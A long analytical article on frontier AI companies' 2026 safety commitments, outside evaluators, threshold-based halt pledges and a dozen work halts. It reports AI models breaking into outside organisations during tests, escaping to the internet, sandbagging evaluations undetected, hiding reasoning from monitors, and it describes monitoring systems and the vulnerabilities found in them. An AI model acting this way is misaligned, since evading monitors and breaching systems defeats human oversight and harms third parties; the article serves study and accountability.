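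Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, doubts that audits alone will have any force. He was discussing proposed legislation, but his worry applies at least as much to a voluntary accord. He expects that xAI or Meta could game a required risk report fairly easily if they wanted to. He also notes that Anthropic wrote one framework to comply with the California law and kept a separate policy, which he regards as the real one.

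### What embedded evaluators have been able to see

In September 2026 Anthropic promised to admit embedded evaluators, and OpenAI made a similar promise. The following month, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, Anthropic gave six METR researchers company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal tools as its own risk assessment teams. It also encouraged staff to talk to the researchers as they would to colleagues.

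METR can publish its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, and Anthropic has given up the right to block them. Anthropic can ask METR to remove only narrow categories of material, including customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR can tell the public what kind of material it removed and whether it thinks the removal was justified.

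METR is the only evaluator in the top tier of Anthropic's three tiers of outside assessment, and no other evaluator has terms as good. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, is in the lowest tier, where evaluators do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish.

METR's best-known work inside Anthropic began before these terms existed. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, is based on access that ran from 12 August to 29 October. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that this project was separate from the embedded evaluators.

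The researchers saw data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and interviewed staff. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), they attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in the company's own research, and stressed that this number was also very uncertain.

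The public cannot check most of this. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR reports that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. METR could share its main conclusions and list the kinds of evidence it could not discuss. McCandlish accepts that the redactions make the work harder to check but defends them, saying the details are commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster.

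The October terms, as UA.News describes them, would allow fewer redactions. They do not list a general right to remove anything that might help a rival, although a company could try to interpret the "model architecture" category broadly. The embedded team's first major publication will be a better test of the promise than the November report.

Mowshowitz welcomes what Anthropic and OpenAI have done but thinks they have already fallen short. He argues that evaluators are not getting the full employee-like access the companies promised, because the companies have intellectual property to protect and sharing it is expensive and awkward. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, a security company, objects that there are too few evaluators. He says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". Anthropic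 has compared its evaluators to the inspectors whom regulators station in large banks, but Krell replies that those banks get whole teams of examiners, backed by decades of established procedure.

Small teams of outsiders have still needed only weeks to find serious faults in the monitoring that companies had adopted. *Updates*, METR's list of publications, describes a test in which one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal AI agents and discovered several new vulnerabilities. In October, one employee from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, did the same at OpenAI with similar results.

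### Why some measures spread faster than others

The leading developers adopt testing readily because they need the results themselves. They have to know what a model can do before selling it, and an embarrassing failure after release is expensive. Mowshowitz considers pre-release testing, including by third parties, already normal at the major labs. Publishing a favourable result takes little extra work, which may be why companies are quicker to report what their models can do than the results of safety evaluations.

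Weight security has less visible benefits, because customers can't easily tell whether it is any good. It also takes engineers away from products and slows researchers down. Companies do have a selfish reason to invest in it, since a thief could hand their most valuable asset to a rival, so those that scored zero in the White House study probably had more security than their scores suggest. But much of the harm from a stolen model would fall on other people, so a company looking after its own interests will tend to spend less on security than the public would want.

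Giving outside evaluators access costs companies little money. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, though companies supply it with access and free use of their models. The main drawback is that an evaluator may publish something embarrassing or leak something useful to a competitor. METR had two security incidents in 2026, including the theft of a key to publicly available models, although it believes the attackers reached no sensitive information. Full openness by one company, like a halt, could help its rivals catch up, so it is harder for a company to offer alone than a misuse filter or a round of testing.

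Evaluators' access has nevertheless grown. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR thanks Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for allowing more direct access to non-public information, and more editorial independence, than in earlier evaluations. But access is still voluntary, and a company with something serious to hide has the strongest reason to refuse it.

Giving METR access to its data also did not slow Anthropic down. During the eleven weeks METR studied the data, the company improved its models at about twice its earlier pace, even as its chief executive called for the industry to slow down.

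## What became of promises to stop at a danger threshold?

A conditional halt commitment, unlike the White House promises, requires a company to stop work if a model becomes dangerous before adequate safeguards are in place. OpenAI loosened its commitment in 2025, and Anthropic withdrew its own in February 2026. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that its model Astra might have reached the highest danger level in its policy, and it released the model 27 days later.

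### From test result to halt

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds for each of three kinds of ability: biological and chemical work, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement. A model reaches the High threshold if it significantly increases an existing danger of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It reaches the Critical threshold if it creates a kind of danger with no ready precedent. In cybersecurity, for example, a model reaches Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended systems without human help.

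Before releasing a model, OpenAI runs automated tests with pass marks it has set in advance. The tests use a version of the model that rarely refuses requests, because refusals would hide what it can do. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, which decides whether the model has crossed a threshold or needs deeper testing.

If the model has crossed a threshold, OpenAI staff report on how it could cause severe harm, the safeguards against each kind of harm, and how well those safeguards work. A model that reaches the High threshold needs adequate safeguards before release. A model that reaches the Critical threshold also needs them during development, and OpenAI promises to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

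The committee only makes recommendations, which OpenAI's leadership can reject. A committee of the board oversees leadership's decisions. Employees can ask for a summary of the test results. OpenAI publishes an account, with any redactions it thinks necessary, when it makes a major release, so outsiders may learn little about a dangerous model that stays inside the company.

A company can keep such a promise without ever halting work if it sees each threshold coming and finishes the safeguards in time.

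### What companies signed in Seoul and wrote into their policies

The UK government published *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* on 21 May 2024. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* reports that the 16 original signatories promised, in the most extreme circumstances, to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below agreed thresholds. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, welcomed this promise. It covers both training and release and makes no exception for what rivals do, but the companies still had to define the thresholds, in consultation with governments and others.

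In its December 2025 comparison, METR found six companies whose policies had conditions for halting both development and release. All six had signed in Seoul. Of the other signatories with policies, Amazon, Naver and xAI had conditions for halting release only, and Cohere had no conditions for halting either. The table shows seven policies from that comparison. A "yes" means METR found conditions for a halt in the policy, not that the company has ever halted.

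| Developer | Release | Development | Room for judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (version 2.2) | Yes | Yes | Anthropic withdrew the pledge in February 2026 |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | It may relax safeguards if a rival lacks comparable ones |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes | Its thresholds mark where a model "may" pose heightened risk |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | It stops development only if it cannot mitigate the risk |
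| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | It uses qualitative thresholds for flexibility |
| Amazon | Yes | No | It chooses which safeguards are "appropriate" |
| xAI | Yes | No | It lists thresholds that it "may utilize" |

Meta promises, in wording that is among the firmest, that "we will stop development" if a model reaches the critical threshold and Meta cannot mitigate the risk. But Meta itself judges whether both conditions are met, and its thresholds depend on whether AI would "uniquely" enable an attack. If a rival's model already made the attack possible, Meta might argue that its own model was not unique, which would amount to an unstated exception based on what rivals do. OpenAI's High threshold for biology avoids this problem because it compares the model with the tools available in 2021, so rivals' later releases do not change the result. OpenAI openly states its own exception for rivals' actions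 elsewhere in its policy.

### OpenAI's exception for rivals

OpenAI had said it would not release any model that posed more than a "medium risk". Fortune (2025) reported that the April 2025 revision of its framework allowed it to release a high-risk model with adequate safeguards, and to consider releasing a critical-risk one if a rival had already released something similar. The change for high-risk models may be smaller than it sounds, because "High" in the revised framework describes what a model can do before safeguards, and a High model with good safeguards may pose little risk.

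The exception for rivals more clearly loosens the promise. OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires if it can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has built or released a High or Critical system without comparable protection. It must also judge that lowering them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

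This clause is a reasonable response to a real problem, because withholding a model protects fewer people if attackers can already use a rival's similar, unprotected one. But if every company had this clause, all of them could lower their safeguards to just above those of the least careful developer. OpenAI would also find the required confirmation difficult, because it cannot easily see a rival's internal safeguards. Rivals can affect OpenAI's decisions even without the clause, since its Safety Advisory Group already considers the risk from other companies' models when it assesses whether safeguards are sufficient.

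OpenAI also removed persuasion from the abilities that could trigger a halt. It argued that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm and that usage rules and monitoring would address it better. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz accepts that society must respond to many aspects of persuasion but says this does not excuse OpenAI. The first version of the framework had a Critical level for content that could convince almost anyone to act on a belief, and OpenAI removed that limit before any model had reached it.

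### How Anthropic's pledge ended

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. Under the original policy, as quoted by PC Gamer, the system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" of more powerful models if the company cannot keep up with its safety procedures. Anthropic defined the early levels in detail but left the fourth and later ones largely undefined, planning to define them once it knew more.

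The third level covers models that could help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons, among other dangers. Anthropic activated that level's safeguards for relevant models in May 2025, including classifiers that block dangerous content, and says it could do so at reasonable cost. The next level would have been harder to meet. One of its thresholds was the ability to give substantial help to a moderately resourced state weapons programme.

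Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect in February 2026, ended the pledge to pause. One reason Anthropic (2026) gives is that it is hard to know when a model has crossed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low, but those tests did not show that the risk was high. A large laboratory trial that it supported also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

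Anthropic had also hoped that reaching a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act. It writes that policy instead shifted towards competitiveness and economic growth. It doubted that one company could build the safeguards needed at the later levels, citing a report by RAND, a research organisation, that calls protection against the most capable state attackers "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined the later levels to be easy to meet, but it thought this would undermine the policy's intended spirit.

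The new policy separates the steps Anthropic plans to take regardless of what its rivals do from those it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic also promises to publish safety goals and grade its own progress towards them, though the goals are not hard commitments. It will publish risk reports every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances.

Anthropic's announcement does not contain the word "pause". However, Firstpost reports that the company told Business Insider it would "no longer abide by its commitment" to pause scaling or delay deployment, citing "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

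The difficulty of building safeguards is a good reason to stop promising them by a certain point, but a poor reason to drop a promise to halt without them, since that promise is meant for cases where the safeguards aren't ready. Competition explains the change better. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic argues that it might fall behind if it kept some commitments that rivals did not match, and that this would be bad for safety. That argument depends on the world being safer with Anthropic at the frontier, which Anthropic has an obvious interest in believing.

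Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments. Some conclude that no developer's safety commitments are worth anything. Critics ask why any other company would make a commitment that Anthropic could not keep. Many now expect Anthropic to make some effort on safety, but not enough to interfere much with its business plans.

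In Anthropic's defence, it had always reserved the right to revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if rivals did not make similar commitments. GovAI adds that the company did not lower any of its existing safeguards. These points answer the charge that the revision made current models less safe. But they do little to make the pledge credible, because rivals have little reason to rely on a promise that a company can cancel shortly before it becomes hard to keep.

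### Can a company bind itself with a threshold?

Thresholds are often vague. OpenAI's cyber threshold depends on what counts as "many" systems and how well defended they must be. But a more exact threshold may be confirmed too late. A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement if it lets the company make a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and sustain that pace for several months. By the time anyone could confirm this, the company would have spent months working at a speed it considers dangerous. OpenAI therefore added an earlier sign, a superhuman research agent, but that is also open to interpretation.

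A company can deal with a vague threshold by acting before it is certain that a model has crossed it. Anthropic applied its third-level safeguards on this basis, and OpenAI reports in its *Frontier Governance Framework* that it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule out that they had. A false alarm does the company little harm if the response is a safeguard, but far more if it is stopping a large training run, so the company has a reason to wait for proof before stopping. A vague threshold may therefore be good enough to trigger safeguards but not a halt.

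The developer also runs the tests. OpenAI chooses them, sets the pass marks and interprets the results. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the 2025 revision, objects that the document contains almost nothing about the evaluations themselves and "isn't much of a commitment". A capable model may also deliberately do badly on the tests. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) discloses that when researchers pushed Astra to evade its monitors, it could underperform in tests without the monitors detecting it.

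Developers sometimes report unwelcome results, as OpenAI did when it rated its Astra model Critical, although that rating also advertises to security customers how powerful the model is. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI will give four outside evaluators, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, access to internal models and systems. METR's assessments will focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. The evaluators can publish findings, but ITPro does not mention any power to stop the run.

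Companies can also rewrite a threshold as their models approach it. In April 2025, OpenAI expected to update its framework before any model reached the Critical level. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* reports that the company was still rewriting the framework on 18 August 2026, eleven days after announcing that Astra might have reached that level.

Some revision is sensible, since Anthropic wrote its first policy when language models were essentially chat interfaces, and Karnofsky had warned that early if-then commitments would need changing. But a company that revises a threshold after seeing the test results invites suspicion. It could reduce that suspicion by applying the old rule to any model already in training and the new rule only to later ones.

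Nobody outside the company enforces most of these promises. California requires large frontier developers to comply with their published frameworks, and OpenAI designates its *Frontier Governance Framework* for this purpose. The explicit stop rule in that framework covers release, and says that OpenAI will not deploy a model whose remaining risk is too high unless it adds safeguards that reduce the risk enough. The promise to halt development is in the *Preparedness Framework*, which OpenAI does not designate, so the law probably does not cover it. A written promise can still help employees and journalists hold the company to account, because they can compare what it does with what it promised.

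The best defence of thresholds is that they prompt companies to build safeguards early, even if no halt follows. Anthropic says its policy pushed staff to develop better classifiers by making safeguards a requirement for launching models. This is Anthropic's assessment of its own policy, and it might have built the classifiers anyway. But outsiders can see that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the policy's publication. Some companies also later built similar classifiers against biological weapons.

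This defence assumes that staff believe the company would stop. Anthropic now relies on public goals to create the same pressure without the threat of a halt. If its safeguards keep improving at the same rate, that threat may have mattered less than the public deadline.

### What the Critical threshold changed at OpenAI

OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) that it "cannot rule out" Critical cyber abilities in Astra. It paused internal work on the model, except where that work already met stronger security controls.

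The promise to halt development is worded too loosely to settle whether OpenAI kept it. Read strictly, the promise required OpenAI to stop all development of Astra until the company had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard. But OpenAI did not formally rate Astra Critical until 1 September, and it could argue that the controls it announced on 7 August already specified those safeguards. In that case, the required halt could have ended almost as soon as it began.

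The threshold did affect safety measures. OpenAI says it extended its monitoring from RL training and evaluations to every use of Astra with tools because of the August finding. The two-week pause in RL training is weaker evidence of the threshold's effect, because the company also links that pause to the break-in at Hugging Face.

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September despite its Critical rating, after judging that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm" and restricting access to its most advanced cyber abilities. In the company's own tests, Astra stayed within its authorised limits better than its predecessor but was less likely to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning, which made it harder to monitor. The framework has no numerical standard for weighing one result against the other, so the decision rested on OpenAI's judgement.

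On 5 November, OpenAI released another model rated Critical, GPT-6 Cyber, to a small group of vetted customers. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that, according to OpenAI, the model had helped develop working exploits for 948 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown. OpenAI has responded to Critical ratings by tightening access and increasing monitoring, while continuing to develop and release the models.

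Developers have also halted work without a written pledge. Anthropic delayed pretraining in November, nine months after withdrawing its pledge. In August, it had said that its most capable models would not need a pause if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that the length and strength of such efforts would depend on market pressure and on how hard it is to verify alignment internally.

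OpenAI has since moved towards a different kind of condition, which requires safety documentation or review before work proceeds. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run. The company's long-term aim is a "safety case", an evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power. By November it required a safety review before a model could move from isolated research to use by employees, and another before release, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

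Under a threshold, work usually continues until tests suggest that a model is dangerous, whereas a safety case requires work to wait until the developer has shown that the model is safe enough. Anthropic found that tests often cannot establish whether a model is dangerous, so this difference could determine whether a company halts. However, OpenAI still reviews its own evidence and describes full safety cases as an aspiration.

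OpenAI's leaders have also proposed that all developers demonstrate adequate safeguards before their models pass shared thresholds, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*. They suggest basing the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) notes that perplexity scores are hard to compare between developers, that outsiders cannot verify OpenAI's figures, and that the proposal does not settle how it would be enforced.

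### What would count as a fair test

The best test of a promise to stop is a case in which a model crosses a threshold, a required safeguard is missing, and the company must choose whether to stop the work its promise covers. Simply counting halts would be unfair to a company that finishes its safeguards on time, because it would have no need to halt.

To judge that choice, outsiders would need to know the threshold, the tests and the required safeguards before the results came in. They would also need the date of each decision and a list of what stopped and what continued. Comparing the company with a rival that had a similar model but no such promise would help show whether the promise changed what the company did.

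Astra provides only part of this evidence. OpenAI had published the threshold almost 16 months earlier, and it said when it had reached its main conclusions. But its framework did not specify the safeguards for a Critical model, so nobody can use it to tell which were missing on 7 August. Anthropic withdrew its pledge before reaching the levels where it expected safeguards to be hardest to build, so the pledge was never tested there.

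## What made developers halt work in 2026?

Anthropic and OpenAI halted parts of their work about a dozen times in 2026. Most halts followed an incident or a worrying test result. The table lists only halts the companies chose themselves, so it excludes the government-ordered suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5.

| What the company halted | Trigger | Length | What carried on | Condition for resuming | Who could check |
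|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: general release of Claude Mythos Preview | The model's cyber abilities | February to June | Restricted access | Anthropic's judgement | Anyone could see it was not on general sale |
| OpenAI: risky tool use by frontier models in research clusters | Break-in at Hugging Face | From July, lifted case by case | Customer products | Safer arrangements for each workload | OpenAI |
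| OpenAI: RL on the latest models meant for deployment | Mainly the break-in | Two weeks | Other research, customer products | Hardened environments, wider monitoring | OpenAI |
| OpenAI: its largest planned RL run | Mainly the break-in | Until 28 August | Smaller runs and evaluations | New safety and security requirements in place | OpenAI |
| OpenAI: Astra work below a new security standard | Early test results | From 7 August, lifted gradually | Work that met the standard | Move to a secure environment | OpenAI, which told the White House |
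| Anthropic: cyber evaluations of unreleased models | Unauthorised access during tests | Weeks for outside tests, less for internal ones | Use of released models | Isolation, live monitoring, new rules for testers | Outside testers, whose work stopped |
| Anthropic: higher-risk RL environments | The same incidents | Several weeks, longer for some | Lower-risk RL | A new classifier or a manual review | Anthropic |
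| OpenAI: most work on its most capable models | A research model reached the internet | 20 September to 1 October | Work on less capable models | Repairs, and no internet access | OpenAI |
| OpenAI: release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Unauthorised behaviour | Open-ended from 28 September | Sale of the earlier Astra | OpenAI's judgement | Anyone could see there was no launch |
| Anthropic: pretraining of its next model | A higher standard, with no incident | At least six weeks, to January | Products, other research | Satisfactory safety and security progress | Anthropic, with a disclosure to investors |
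| Anthropic: use of each new frontier model to build others | Fear of runaway self-improvement | 14 days per model | Safety research | The 14 days end | Anthropic |
| Anthropic: general release of new frontier models | Weak detection of misuse | Open-ended from November | Models already on sale | Better detection | Anyone could see there was no launch |

### OpenAI's August pause

OpenAI disclosed a pause in internal deployment on 20 July and a larger set of halts on 18 August. The larger set began after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The company immediately stopped the riskiest tool use in its research clusters, then restored a limited, more secure way for models to run code. It also suspended reinforcement learning on the latest models it planned to deploy for two weeks.

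OpenAI halted some work on Astra on 7 August because the model might have Critical cyber abilities, not because of the break-in, in which Astra had played no part. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had voluntarily informed the administration of its plans to delay the release.

OpenAI considered frontier RL runs among its riskiest work because they can give a capable model access to tools, sensitive systems and networks. During pretraining, by contrast, a model takes no actions. Stopping RL therefore removed much of the immediate danger while leaving much of the company's work unaffected. Fortune reported that work on customer products and some other research continued.

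OpenAI spent the two weeks attacking and repairing its research environments and extending its monitoring. The monitoring had previously concentrated on internal deployments and frontier RL runs, and had not covered every run in which a model used tools. The new system covers all RL training and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Detectors check the model's internal activity for every token, or fragment of text, it produces. They pass suspicious cases to slower automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and any available reasoning. The system uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors.

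The company also began to separate its systems more strictly, so that one compromised program would not be enough to give a model internet access. Safety and alignment research moved into the new environments first.

OpenAI kept its largest planned RL run, for future versions of Astra, on hold for longer. Meanwhile, it used smaller runs to study how models behaved and whether the safeguards worked. The large run went ahead on 28 August. OpenAI described it as "planned" in one post and "restarted" in the next, so it is unclear whether the halt interrupted the run or delayed its start. On 1 September, the company was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

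There is some evidence that Astra behaved better than its predecessor by then. OpenAI built a test from the hardest tasks in the evaluation that had led to the break-in, to see whether a model would attack nearby systems instead of doing the task. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, tried to in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. The pause may have contributed little to this, because OpenAI attributes the improvement to several long-running efforts.

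OpenAI also concluded from later testing that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the break-in. If so, it could have avoided the incident by using them in its internal tests, and part of the August work was bringing those tests up to the standards it already had for public products.

Astra went on sale on 3 September, six days after the large run restarted. OpenAI had delayed parts of Astra's development and release, but the longest hold on training affected only later versions. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI built Astra on its largest training run to date, with more than 100,000 GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing.

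### OpenAI's September pause

The August safeguards did not prevent another escape. On 20 September, 23 days after the large run restarted, an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access.

The incident almost certainly happened on 20 September, the date given by the Press Trust of India. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI resumed work on 1 October, which the company described as 11 days after the pause began, so the pause also began on 20 September. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the incident to 2 September, probably because a typo dropped the zero from "20".

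The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI stopped the affected run and said it would also pause "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models. This was the broadest halt of the year. In August, the company had let smaller runs continue while it put the largest on hold.

During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments, and they succeeded. The agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in how OpenAI had configured its services, and used these to move between systems and reach the internet. They also found ways to communicate across barriers meant to keep them apart.

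One of the flaws was in Brotli, a data compression tool that many websites and web programs rely on. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) explains that Brotli's maintainers had fixed the underlying fault in February but had not released a new version. They released one after OpenAI told them about the danger, so the search also led to a repair for organisations with no connection to OpenAI.

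OpenAI resumed after fixing the weaknesses, improving its monitoring and shutdown systems, and cutting frontier training off from the internet. It says its agents found no route to the internet that they could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, which doesn't rule out a route that is harder to exploit.

The public learned of the restart on 23 October, three weeks after it happened. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research published the results of a pilot review from earlier in the year. They had found several vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI told them it had since patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but The Straits Times reports that the two groups had not verified the fixes.

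OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra during the September pause. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that OpenAI's researchers had raised safety concerns and that the company said it had to balance the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour. Isolating training runs better would not have solved this problem, because customers would have given the model access to their own systems.

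### Anthropic's November delay

Anthropic's delay was the only halt in the table to affect pretraining. The company disclosed it in its stock-market prospectus on 26 October, five weeks before Amodei's essay. According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic told investors that it would start pretraining "more than a month" late so that it could make the new model's weights harder to steal. It listed the delay among the risks to investors and warned that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and reduce its revenue.

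Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November, and Amodei published his essay on 30 November. He said the delay was at least six weeks, from November to January, and that its second purpose was to improve the model's alignment. Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says* quotes him as saying the delay was "not due to any safety or security incidents" or to credible concern that one had occurred.

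It makes sense to improve security before pretraining because there are no valuable weights to steal until training produces them. Anthropic has built highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and is replacing some outside software with its own. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mostly from the teams that train and run its models. It is now moving more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders.

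Anthropic has also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Amodei says AI-driven searches are finding similar numbers across the industry. If he is right, rivals that have not made a similar effort are training new models on systems with thousands of unfixed flaws.

The company is improving the model's pretraining data and RL environments. Before it uses major changes to its algorithms in training, it is also assessing whether they would make a model less safe or harder to monitor.

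Around the same time, Anthropic also delayed the full internal deployment of a frontier model and paused the general release of new frontier models. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes the release pause as a way to let safety and security catch up with development. Anthropic has made better detection of misuse the condition for ending the pause.

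Amodei wants Congress to make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build others, but Anthropic has adopted a wait of only 14 days for itself. Global News takes the difference as a sign of pressure from investors. Race models would also predict this difference, because a voluntary wait, unlike a law, doesn't delay Anthropic's rivals. Amodei said the company might lengthen the wait over time, and that even a short wait stops a new model from immediately improving its successor.

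### Incidents, test results and precautions

Six of the twelve halts in the table were at least partly responses to incidents. In those cases, the companies stopped the work that had gone wrong or work with similar access, and left their products on sale. When companies halted because of a model's capabilities or its behavior in tests, they tended to hold back a release. Astra was a partial exception, because OpenAI also paused internal work on it.

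One company's incident could also lead to a halt at another. OpenAI's July disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,000 evaluation runs, and it found that Claude had broken into three organisations. Anthropic realised that it had mostly relied on a single defence, the way each test environment was set up. It halted the affected evaluations while it built a classifier that could block an attempted escape before it took effect.

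Anthropic also paused its higher-risk RL environments, although the incidents had happened in tests. It had reason to think faulty environments were part of the cause. In an experiment, staff trained a model on 80 environments in which models had cheated or could have. In simulations, that model broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems, misbehaving more than Anthropic's public models did. Pausing such environments may remove one source of dangerous behaviour, though Anthropic does not believe it is the only one.

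Incidents alone do not explain which developers halted work. Meta disclosed on 5 August that its Muse model had broken into another company during a test, and blamed a misconfiguration. Google disclosed on 18 September, after an inquiry from the Wall Street Journal, that Gemini had broken into three companies in a test the previous May. These incidents resembled Anthropic's, but KTVU mentions no halt in either case. Google or Meta may have stopped some work privately.

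An incident was not always necessary. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview and delayed pretraining without one, though the delay followed a difficult summer. In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that recent months had convinced him that investing in safety was not enough and that progress in capabilities had to slow. One of his reasons was how fast AI had advanced since roughly the start of summer. The incidents may have influenced the November decision without directly causing it.

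Halts after incidents were usually short. OpenAI's September pause lasted 11 days and its RL pause two weeks, while Anthropic held Mythos back for about four months and will delay pretraining for at least six weeks. The triggers may explain the difference, since an incident often exposes a particular fault that a company can plausibly declare fixed, while "good enough alignment" has no such clear endpoint. But with so few cases, the difference may have little to do with the triggers.

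The halts also stopped different types of work, so ranking them by length alone would be misleading. A company that withholds a model can still use it internally and learn from it. A four-month halt to general release may therefore set back research less than a two-week halt to RL would, though it gives up more revenue.

### Halts, or safety measures that took time to install?

OpenAI said it slowed down to take "the time necessary" to meet its standards. If the new monitoring and isolation had been ready in July, OpenAI would probably have had little reason to suspend RL for two weeks. The same is true of Anthropic's pauses in August. Work did stop in these cases, but the length of each halt depended on how long the company needed to install safeguards. A company that installs them faster could respond to the same danger with a shorter halt.

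The companies could also have kept working during the installation. In April, Anthropic began a large security effort that took priority over research where necessary. Each reassigned team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its usual work, but the company announced no general halt to training. The July incidents led to a halt because they made Anthropic unwilling to keep running its riskiest RL environments while it built the new classifier.

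The 14-day wait is a clearer case of a halt in which the delay itself is the safety measure. It is meant to slow recursive self-improvement and give people time to study a new model before it contributes to the next one, and a company cannot end it early by installing a safeguard. Amodei compares it to a control rod, which keeps the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor from running out of control. GPT-6.1 Astra was shelved because of the model's own behaviour, so that was not a pause to install a safeguard either.

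The pretraining delay serves both purposes. Anthropic can cite computing clusters and repairs that it wanted to finish first, but Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks* quotes Amodei as saying that the restart also depends on "safety and security progress". The company can count the flaws it has repaired, but it is harder to judge whether alignment has improved enough, and that judgement could justify a much longer delay.

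Someone who wants a halt may therefore get one by insisting that a safeguard be in place before work continues. But the halt will usually end when the safeguard is ready, even if they wanted more time to understand the model.

### How sceptics see the delay

Tech Trenches says Anthropic's November announcement repackaged an old fact for a new audience. The company told investors before the listing that the delay was a risk, then presented it to the public afterwards as leadership. In the meantime, it released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. Anthropic's share price rose on the day the essay was published.

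The newsletter contrasts the pretraining delay with the Mythos release. Amodei wrote on X in October that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". That halt lasted longer than the pretraining delay, but Anthropic publicized it less.

Anthropic had also disclosed the delay earlier, in its prospectus, where it told potential investors that the delay might put it at a disadvantage. It had an obvious reason to appear fast then, so it is less likely to have invented the delay for the November essay. The disclosure does not show that pretraining would otherwise have begun on time, since a company running late for ordinary reasons could still call the extra weeks a safety measure. METR's embedded evaluators could check the original schedule if Anthropic showed it to them.

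The product releases are weak evidence against the delay. Pretraining comes early in a model's development, so a late start in November would affect products months later, not those launched that month. The releases show that Anthropic has not yet lost much revenue from the delay. Investors will have a better idea of its cost when the next generation of models is due.

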